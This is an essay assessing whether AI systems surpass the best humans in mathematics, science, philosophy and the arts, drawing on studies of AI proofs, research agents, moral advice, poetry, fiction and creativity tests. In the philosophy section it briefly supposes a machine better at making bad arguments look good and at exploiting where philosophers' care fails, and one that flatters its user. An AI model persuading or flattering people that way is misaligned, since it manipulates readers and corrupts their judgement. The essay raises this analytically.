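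It is hard to say how much of this is brilliance and how much is labour. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On that view, the model did the long, skilled work needed to finish a programme that one exceptional person had begun. Witten sees no such starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof of it is "pretty far off". The mass gap would therefore test whether machines can succeed where people haven't already found the way.

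### Credit

Lean can show that a proof is right but not who had the idea. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working towards Navier-Stokes with AI tools, including OpenAI's, starting from a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster believes the company knew far more about his approach than it admits. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, though it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly.

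Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) focuses on whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work. The credit controversy also matters for judging the machine, because reaching a result alone is much more impressive than completing a half-finished idea from training data, and outsiders can't tell which the system did.

Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is valuable, because when people are deciding what to work on, the hardest thing to know is often whether a problem can be solved now.

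Biology has had a similar dispute. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If the group is right, it may have made the central observation, and Claude may have only recognised what it meant, or done less. A record of what the group told the model, and when, would help to settle the matter, as would a new trial in which the model had access only to published work.

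### Experiments

Outside mathematics, credit is one complication and the time it takes to test ideas is another. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a machine's ideas is right. If the ideas are proofs and a computer can check each one in an hour, 1,000 computers will find the right one in an hour. If the ideas are about an enzyme and each test takes a week, one laboratory would need about 19 years to test all 1,000. More laboratories would help, but each needs people, equipment and materials.

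Experiments also give wrong answers. If a test wrongly supports 5 per cent of false ideas, 1,000 ideas will yield about 50 false positives along with the one real discovery. Only about one positive result in 50 would be right, and somebody would have to repeat the experiments to identify it. Lean's error rate is close to zero, so a mathematician can generate ideas without being selective and keep whatever passes. A biologist who did that would get mostly false leads, so good judgement about which ideas to test matters far more in a laboratory.

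The difference also affects training, because no laboratory can check as many answers as a proof checker can. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as maths and coding. That would fit the "contingent" view, in which developers improve each ability separately, and would make the results of 2026 weaker evidence of machines' ability in biology than their fame suggests.

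### Research without a set question

AI research is a middle case, because the experiments run on computers but no proof checker can certify that a finding is interesting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed similarly on one of the papers.

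Two cases can't establish a rate, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents managed the programming but failed at deciding what evidence would answer the question. One would expect this if models learn best from tasks that a computer can mark.

A larger pair of studies looked at research ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, and had a language model write ideas on the same topics. Other experts, who didn't know who or what had written each idea, rated the model's ideas as more novel, by 5.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 10.

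The same researchers then had 43 experts each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and asked for blind reviews of the finished work. Ratings fell further for the machine's ideas than for the human ones on every measure. The machine's ideas lost their lead, and on several measures the human ideas scored slightly higher. A proposal can sound original because sensible researchers would avoid it, and reviewers often can't see the problem until someone carries it out.

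These studies used a model from 2024, and today's models may do better. The human standard was also low, since most of the researchers had thought up their idea on the spot. Even if the model had outperformed them, it would only have beaten quick ideas from competent specialists, not the best scientists' choices of what to work on for a decade.

### The general relativity test

People had posed every famous problem that machines solved in 2026. Riemann's achievement in 1859 was seeing that the zeros of a function control the primes, more than solving a problem, and it gave number theorists a question to work on for the next 167 years. Machines may have contributed concepts of comparable value that no one has noticed. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.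 If he was right, Claude and Alpöge's 17 million lines contain one of these, and finding it could take years.

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this deeper ability, which the philosopher Margaret Boden would call transformational creativity. Train a model only on what people knew in 1911, and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (Lerchner's version, with a model that knows only what people knew before Newton, is far harder.)

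Part of the answer would be easy to mark. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, and a and e the average radius and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, and 415 orbits a century give the missing 43. A model that derived this from a general principle, without adjusting anything to fit, would have something very like Einstein's theory.

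The cutoff date changes what the test measures. Einstein had his starting idea in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. By 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends starlight, although his figure was half the correct one. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read all this, along with Riemann's 1854 work on curved geometry. It would still have to combine these ideas, which is hard, but a model with a 1906 cutoff would also have to find the starting idea itself.

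Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, only on old texts. For some of the models, the texts end in 1913. The researchers built them for historical research, not to rediscover physics, and used about 80 billion tokens of text, less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for its 2024 model Llama 3. Nobody seems to have reported a system that passed Hassabis's test, but failure by a model this small would be weak evidence about what larger ones could do. There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a strong model in the usual way. Adding modern text would supply more, but a single modern sentence about curved space could reveal the answer.

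Even if the model passed, the result would be ambiguous, because whoever ran the test would already know which problem to pose. Asking a model to "find a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity" gives it the question that Einstein had to choose for himself while most physicists worked on other problems. It would be fairer to ask the model which problem in physics most deserved ten years of work, and why, and to give no hint if it chose something other than gravity.

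One test that would avoid hindsight is whether human researchers begin to organise their own work around a concept that a machine introduced. If they do, the machine will have done what Riemann and Einstein did. This test is slow. Einstein used Riemann's geometry 61 years after Riemann invented it, and almost nobody in 1854 could have guessed what it would be for.

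## Machines and the best philosophers

It is unclear what a machine would have to do to surpass the best philosophers, because philosophers disagree about most of the answers in their field. They also have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can certify a theorem that nobody has understood.

### What counts as better philosophy

A machine might produce more valid arguments than any philosopher. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This is a very low standard, since "the moon is made of cheese, so the moon is made of cheese" is valid.

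New distinctions are harder to produce and more useful. In the 1970s Saul Kripke distinguished whether a truth could have been otherwise from whether we can know it without observation. On his view, water could not have been anything but H₂O, yet chemists had to discover that it was H₂O. Philosophers who disagree about almost everything else use this distinction, so they can recognise a good distinction without first settling their disagreements. Counting distinctions would be pointless, though, because anyone can draw useless ones.

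Influence is easier to measure, for example by citations, but it depends on more than merit. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers links how well one view fared partly to the professional power of its leading critic, W. V. Quine. A machine could become influential simply by publishing more than everyone else.

The usual ranking of philosophers doesn't closely match how true their conclusions are, although most people would probably choose truth as the standard. Descartes argued that the mind is not physical. Most philosophers today think he was wrong, but hardly any would leave him off a list of the greatest. Chalmers recalls the Harvard philosopher Burton Dreben telling him that "great philosophers don't argue", apparently meaning that they are great because of the framework they offer. Philosophers' conclusions are also hard to grade because there is no agreed set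 of answers.

### How little philosophers agree

In 2009 Chalmers and David Bourget sent 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition. About 47 per cent replied. The table gives the most popular answer to six of the questions, counting everyone who accepted it or leaned towards it.

| Question | Most popular answer | Share |
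|---|---|---|
| The external world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% |
| God | Does not exist | 73% |
| Free will | Exists, and is compatible with determinism | 59% |
| The mind | Is physical | 57% |
| Moral facts | Exist | 56% |
| Theory of right and wrong | Deontology, which stresses duties | 26% |

In the last row, 24 per cent chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Whichever of the three theories is right, at least 74 per cent of these philosophers didn't choose it, so a machine that had found it would seem mistaken to most experts.

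Chalmers judges a field's progress by how far its experts come to agree over time. Disagreement at one moment doesn't rule out progress, because a field's big questions are usually the ones still in dispute. Of the 23 problems the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900, Chalmers counts about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close.

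Ranking philosophers by their conclusions requires taking sides. Suppose a deontologist, a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist each grade a machine that defends consequentialism. The consequentialist puts it near the top and the other two near the bottom, and all three may be grading competently. Asking only the best philosophers doesn't help, because, as Chalmers observes, they seem to disagree about as much as the rest.

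Philosophers do agree about many smaller results, especially negative ones. For example, nearly all accept that two cases Edmund Gettier published in 1963 refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which had seemed plausible for centuries. In a similar case, you look at a clock at noon and it shows twelve, but it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have good reason for it, yet you don't seem to know the time. Experts would recognise a good counterexample of this kind, so they could compare a machine with the best human philosophers at finding them.

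### The Dennett model

The first well-known test of a machine philosopher measured how well it could imitate a human one. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser gave OpenAI's GPT-3 further training on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking out the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

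The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51 per cent of the time, but the researchers had expected 80 per cent. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, and 98 people recruited online did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

The 51 per cent figure understates how well the experts did, because each question included four machine answers alongside Dennett's. They picked each machine answer about 12 per cent of the time on average, so they were about four times as likely to pick Dennett's. If that ratio held with only one machine answer, they would choose correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

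GPT-3 is also very old by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably fool more experts. But even a perfect imitation would show only that a machine can write short answers like Dennett's. Schwitzgebel and colleagues didn't claim that the model had philosophical beliefs, or that it had passed a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine at length. If the model had answered a question better than Dennett could, an expert might have rejected the answer because it didn't sound like him.

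### Moral advice

Later tests asked people which advice was better instead of who wrote it. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times Magazine*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the study used 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance.

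Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. They used the older GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example, to reduce the effect of differences in style. Judges who didn't know the source either rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7 or chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's.

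| Judges | Number | Chose the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 100 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 69 | 51.3% |
| Ethics academics and clergy | 17 | 55.5% |

The numbers combine both tasks, and only 11 of the 17 experts made choices. Their result is compatible with a true preference for the machine anywhere from about 34 to 75 per cent, so it is weak evidence about whether experts prefer either source. The usefulness ratings, which came from all three groups, were almost equal.

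People's judgements of advice also depend on who they think wrote it. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 per cent preferred a human adviser before they had seen any advice. After reading both answers, 53.2 per cent chose the human's when they knew the source, compared with 46.3 per cent when it was hidden. *A moral Turing test* likewise reports that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed were human, whatever the real source. Blind judging removes this bias, but good prose can still sway the judges.

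Some evidence suggests that prose matters. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong, without telling them the source. The adults rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the difference came from how the model wrote. The students were also a weak standard, since few of them would have had Appiah's training.

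The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, objects that someone reading quickly may reject an answer Appiah reached after long thought. This seems right. Even nine thousand raters would only give a more precise estimate of what casual readers like, but would not give better evidence about who is right. An answer can also be useful without being morally correct. A reader who wants to keep an inheritance secret from a brother may find it very useful to be told that this is fine.

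Even if the machine's advice were better, no one ranks philosophers by their advice columns. Appiah has to give a stranger a sensible answer in a few hundred words, mostly by applying principles that readers already accept. A machine could do that better than anyone and still never produce a distinction like Kripke's.

### Philosophy written with machines

Journal articles are a better test, because specialists referee them and expect something new. At least one journal has published an article that Claude largely wrote. According to Bubbles, a site that collects blog posts, Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis and worked with Claude as a "heavy-handed supervisor" might work with a PhD student. He also developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. He is the article's only listed author, and Claude appears in the acknowledgments.

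So a machine can do much of the work on a publishable article. One success doesn't show how often a machine can do this, and Goldstein's choice of thesis may have been the hardest part. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, makes AI's contributions easier to judge by documenting the exchanges with AI that produced the article.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which specialists review articles by current models and by leading philosophers on the same topics, without knowing who wrote them. Such an experiment would still measure reviewers' opinions of the articles, but the reviewers would be experts reading carefully.

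Ordinary peer review is becoming less informative. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that a journal's approval is evidence that an argument deserves attention, and that knowing a respected colleague chose each word is evidence too. Suppose referees accept 80 per cent of good articles and 5 per cent of bad ones. If one submission in 20 is good, about 46 per cent of accepted articles will be good. If a large number of machine-written submissions reduces that share to one in 100, only about 14 per cent of accepted articles will be good, even if the referees are just as careful.

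Referees may also be less careful, or may be AI models. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes a PhD student's suspicion that a referee had used AI. Models that review the work of similar models may have the same blind spots, as copies of the Go program KataGo did when they trained against one another.

### Checking and finding

Checking the arguments themselves might avoid these problems, since answers are often easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 works. A machine might likewise find arguments that no philosopher could have found but that any good philosopher could assess.

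This is right about validity. An argument that Chalmers has defended shows that the difficulty is with premises. In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience.

1. We can coherently conceive of zombies.
2. If we can coherently conceive of them, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

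Software could verify in a fraction of a second that the zombie argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but this would give philosophers no reason to change their views on the premises themselves. In the 2009 survey, 16 per cent said that zombies are inconceivable, which denies the first premise, and 36 per cent said that they are conceivable but not possible, which denies the second. Another 23 per cent accepted that zombies are possible.

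Chalmers thinks this is typical. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, and scientists from observations, but philosophical arguments for strong conclusions almost always need some further premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. The usual result is what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side learns what it must accept to keep its view. A machine could greatly speed up this process without bringing the sides to agreement.

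The programmer Wei Dai discusses related problems in posts on the website LessWrong, including *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works. He argues that people sometimes make philosophical progress without understanding how, which makes it hard to build a machine that does the same. He worries that AI could therefore speed up technology much more than philosophy. He also suggests that philosophical debates may have no natural end, because someone can always find a new consideration.

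If he is right, even checking an argument could be a huge task. Suppose an argument faces ten serious objections, each objection has a good reply, and each reply faces ten serious objections of its own. After five rounds there are 100,000 lines of argument to follow. A debate between two machines would help, because the machine attacking the argument could pick the strongest objection each time, leaving a human judge with five objections and five replies. But the judge would still have to decide which machine was right at the end of that line. If it ended with the question of whether everything conceivable is possible, philosophers would be as divided as before.

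### The problem of the judge

If a machine reasoned better than every philosopher, comparing its answers with theirs could hide this. Suppose philosophers answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the majority is right on 60. One machine copies the majority's answers, so it is also right on 60. A second machine is right on 90: 54 of the 60 questions the majority got right and 36 of the 40 it got wrong. If we grade the machines by how often they agree with the majority, the first scores 100 and the second scores 58, because the second agrees with the majority only on the 54 questions both got right and the 4 both got wrong.

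Training has the same problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its one trainer would say. Developers can combine many people's verdicts instead, but then they reward the machine for answers the group approves of, and the group isn't necessarily right either.

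The better machine could try to explain its reasoning. Philosophers change their minds when they meet good arguments, at least on questions where they had no firm view, and a better reasoner should find more of those arguments. But it might also be better at making bad arguments look good. In the experiments where AI out-persuaded champion debaters, the accuracy of its claims made little difference to its success. Philosophers are more careful than most people, but they have human limits, and the machine might be able to identify exactly where their care fails.

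The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen's definition of a successful argument partly avoids this. As Chalmers explains it, an argument succeeds if it would convince ideal reasoners who began with no opinion, even with an ideal opponent arguing the other side. No such people exist, but philosophers with no settled view could stand in for the reasoners, and a second machine, about as able as the first, could stand in for the opponent. If the first machine won whichever side it took, its victories would be evidence of its persuasive skill, not of the truth of its conclusions.

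A machine's record on questions that experts can settle would be better evidence. Researchers could ask it to find mistakes in published articles and count how often the authors concede. They could also train a model only on texts from before 1963, ask whether knowledge is justified true belief, and see whether it finds Gettier's objection. They would need to choose the cutoff carefully, because Russell described a similar case in 1948, in which a man looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. A machine that beat every philosopher at such tasks would deserve more attention on the big questions, though skill at refuting theories may not carry over to finding true ones.

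Agreement among machines is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten models all rejected free will, their agreement might reflect a good argument that people have missed, or it might only reflect similar training texts. Agreement among models with different designs and different training texts would be more informative, but most current models are trained on much the same writing.

None of these methods would help much if human minds can't grasp the answers, as McGinn believes of consciousness. Chalmers leaves open whether we can answer the big questions, and mentions that machines more intelligent than us might eventually answer them. The machines might agree on the answers, while we could only decide whether to trust them. We already trust experts whose work we can't follow, such as engineers, because we can see that their bridges stay up, but we have no such test for a theory of free will.

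### Understanding for oneself

Another view is that an answer from a machine would miss the purpose of philosophy. In a 2020 survey of a wider group of philosophers, 56 per cent chose understanding as philosophy's most important aim and 42 per cent chose truth or knowledge (they could choose more than one). If the aim is for each inquirer to understand, a machine can't achieve it for us.

A post on the blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects to machines for a related reason. It complains that philosophers with two dozen colleagues to talk to choose to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT" and have lost the idea of philosophy as a Socratic exercise. Socrates questioned people until they saw the problems in their own beliefs. In principle a machine could do this too, perhaps more patiently than a colleague, but one that flattered its user would make those problems harder to see.

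Chalmers values understanding but thinks it is too modest a main goal for philosophy. Many people take up philosophy because they want to know whether they have free will, and they would be glad to have the answer even if someone else found it.

Insisting on understanding everything for oneself also limits which questions a person can answer. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that philosophers study small questions largely because the answers might help answer a bigger one, yet they are very suspicious of relying on one another's findings. If a big question depended on ten smaller ones and each took ten years to work through, nobody who refused to rely on others would live long enough to answer it. Physicists avoid this problem by trusting results they haven't checked. Philosophers have less reason to trust one another's results because their experts disagree, so their refusal may be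 an effect of slow progress as well as a cause.

The argument from understanding doesn't show that humans are better philosophers than machines either. A machine can't understand something for a reader, but neither can Kant, and people don't consider him a worse philosopher for that. He can only help the reader understand, and a machine might help more. Whether it does would be easier to test than whether its conclusions are true. Researchers could randomly assign students to a machine or an excellent human teacher. Later, the students would work without help to explain the best case for a view they reject and find the flaw in an argument they haven't seen before.

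## Machines and the best writers, artists and composers

Most philosophers think their questions have right answers, even if they can't agree on them. It is less clear that questions about artistic merit do. If one reader prefers Milton and another prefers greetings-card verse, perhaps neither is mistaken, in which case there are no best poets for a machine to surpass.

### Hume's judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepted that beauty is in the mind of the perceiver, not in the object. But he thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor 17th-century poet, as Milton's equal, and compared this to saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. In his view, people treat all tastes as equal only when the works are close in quality.

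Hume explained this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. A good critic likewise notices qualities that other people miss. Hume's ideal critics have good sense, fine perception, practice in the art, wide experience of other works and no prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He also treated lasting popularity as evidence of quality. Fashion can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and still pleased them in London two thousand years later.

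It is hard to identify these critics without first deciding which works are good. Hume admitted that this was embarrassing, and answered that a person's good sense and freedom from prejudice are matters of fact, which people can argue about like any others. Verdicts can also change. Hume thought it as obvious that Joseph Addison was a better writer than John Bunyan as that Milton was better than Ogilby, but today many more people read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* than anything by Addison.

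Hume also thought that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader might love Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50 without being wrong at any age. Hume's standard therefore ranks Milton above Ogilby but doesn't have to rank Ovid against Horace.

### A poet and a composer

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) examines an argument that some works and artists can't be ranked, even as equals. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, but the argument also applies to a poet and a composer.

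1. Keats was neither more nor less creative than Schubert.
2. Imagine a second Keats, identical except that one of his odes is slightly more inventive. He is more creative than the real Keats.
3. The second Keats is still not more creative than Schubert.
4. So the real Keats and Schubert were not equally creative.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. If two sticks are the same length, a third stick slightly longer than one is longer than both.

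One objection is that either Keats or Schubert was more creative, or they were exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Chang replies with a simpler case. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. This person doesn't seem to be missing any fact about their own taste.

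Philosophers disagree about whether artists as different as Keats and Schubert can be compared. Many conclude that they can't, while Chang argues that they can. Suppose we make Schubert worse little by little until we reach a composer with almost no talent. Keats was plainly more creative than that composer. Chang thinks no single small change could turn two artists who can be compared into two who can't, so Keats must also be comparable with the real Schubert. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think "more creative" is vague, like "bald", so close cases have no definite answer.

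A simple model, which isn't Chang's, shows what this means for machines. Suppose creativity consists of originality and craft, and fair critics may count either up to twice as much as the other. The poet scores 8 for originality and 6 for craft, and the composer scores 6 and 8. The poet wins 22 to 20 if originality counts double, but loses 20 to 22 if craft does. If the poet's originality rose to 8.5, the critics would still disagree. But a weak writer who scores 3 and 2 loses to both under any weighting.

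The same thing can happen within one art, for example between Dickinson and Whitman. A machine could therefore be clearly better than almost every living poet while the greatest poets have no agreed order. Machines might also never visibly overtake one of those poets. If successive machines scored 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 for originality and 6 for craft, each would be better than the last, but none would be better than an artist who scored 6 for originality and 8 for craft. To be better than that artist, a machine with the same craft score would need an originality score above 10.

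### Readers who rarely read poetry

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of machine poetry. They chose five poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath, and used the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 produced in the style of each. Readers were slightly worse than chance at telling the machine's poems from the poets'. Other readers, who rated poems for qualities such as beauty, originality and rhythm, tended to rate the machine's higher.

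The readers were far from Hume's ideal critics. Davis (2024) points out in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that 90 per cent read poetry a few times a year or less, and that two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they were judging. Porter and Machery suggested that people liked the machine's poems partly because they were easier to understand. The human poems were by great poets but short and not very well known, so few were the poets' best.

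Davis found the machine's poems so formulaic that one rule identifies most of them. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line verses that rhyme AABB or ABAB. It is right about 88 per cent of the time, and mainly errs by attributing Shakespeare's own sonnets to ChatGPT. Some of the machine's poems were partly copied. One poem meant to imitate Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one meant to imitate Dickinson began with a whole stanza of hers.

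Readers also misjudged poems before machines wrote any. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students discussed poems without knowing who wrote them. Several praised some empty verse by Alfred Noyes, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read. A machine that pleases readers like these may have learned only to write appealing but empty verse.

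### Trained writers as judges

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used better judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruiting 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. All received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage.

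Readers then compared one human passage with one machine passage without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. In a second round, the researchers further trained 30 separate copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine passage.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
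| Ordinary models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Specially trained models, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Specially trained models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for ordinary models are conversions from the study's odds ratios.)

The special training reversed the trained writers' verdict. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this partly to the machine losing habits, such as clichés, that had put these readers off. On quality, the machine's lead among trained writers is modest, and the data are compatible with a true share in its favour of about 52 to 63 per cent.

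The results also give Hume some support. The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did about the quality of the second set of passages. Their agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People who know an art seem to respond to something they share, while the general readers' 70 per cent is an average of very different tastes. *The New York Times* later ran a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54 per cent preferred the machine's, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

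But the comparison included no one's best work. The human writers were talented but early in their careers, and the researchers paid them $75 a passage to imitate another author. The model had trained on everything that author had published, while the writers received 20 excerpts. Readers never judged whether the machine wrote better than Han Kang, because her passage appeared only as a guide to her style. The study shows that a machine can beat skilled imitators at imitation. To test a machine against the best writers, researchers could commission a new passage from each author and have readers compare it blind with one by the model trained on that author's books.

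### Pictures and music

Research on visual art has produced similar results with similar limits. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, published in 2024, reports that people couldn't reliably distinguish AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more. The researchers chose the human images, so a different selection might have changed the preference. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, but the result of such a comparison would still depend on which human images were chosen. A preference for a machine's pictures over one set of human pictures is weak evidence of how the machine compares with Rembrandt.

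An older test, in music, did include a great artist's work. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach, one by Bach himself, one by the music professor Steve Larson, and one by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's.

EMI analysed a composer's scores and recombined patterns from them, so its Bach-style pieces depended on Bach's own work. Mistaking one of them for Bach doesn't mean a listener thinks it as good as his best, since he also wrote ordinary pieces. In a harder test, a current system and several leading composers would write new works in styles of their own, and experienced musicians would compare them over repeated hearings. In almost all blind tests, judges give a verdict after one reading or hearing, but Hume thought that critics should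 examine a work more than once, because some beauty pleases at first and soon becomes tiresome.

### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have tried to measure creativity without asking people to judge a finished work. Many of their tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible. A program scores the list by how rarely the words appear in similar contexts, so "cat" and "algebra" score higher than "cat" and "dog".

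Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on this task. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with a much larger group of 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, and at its most random setting its average score was higher than 72 per cent of people's. But the top half of people had a higher average score than any model tested, including models released up to June 2025.

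This result is weaker evidence of a lead for the most creative people than it seems. The researchers picked the top half of people by their scores on the same test, then compared them with each model's average over 500 attempts. Even if people and a model had the same distribution of scores, the top half of people would beat the model's average. On a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so the result shows only that no model's average reached roughly that level. A fair comparison would give the top scorers a second test, since some of them were lucky in the first, or compare them with each model's best attempts.

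The number of attempts also affects scores on other creativity tests. If a person's ideas vary in quality along a bell curve, the best of 5 will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above their usual level, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A machine can list 50 uses for a brick in seconds. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed the research in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* and found that models beat the average person in most comparisons, but that their lead was smaller when they could give only as many answers as people did. In one test that asked for interpretations of ambiguous shapes, the machine's answers were more varied on average, but the best human answers beat the machine's best.

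The word test may also have little to do with art. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that it mainly measures novelty, and compares models with a program that picks words at random from a dictionary. The program has no creativity, but the words it picks are often far apart in meaning. People who score high on the word test also tend to do better on other creativity tests, but this may not be true of machines.

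Models' creative abilities also vary by task. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, found that no model led in every area. Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but wasn't among the top five in any other area, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead in figurative language. Huang and colleagues describe another benchmark on which models' general ability poorly predicted how well they came up with scientific ideas.

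### One work and a body of work

A writer's reputation usually rests on many works, and comparing single passages can miss repetition across a collection. In the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 put the word "microscope" in 70 per cent of its lists and "elephant" in 60 per cent. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, used "ocean" in over 90 per cent. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in only 1.4 per cent of lists. Each of GPT-4's lists could score well on its own, even though the same words kept recurring across them. Davis noticed similar repetition in ChatGPT's five imitations of T. S. Eliot, all of which contained "city" or "cityscape".

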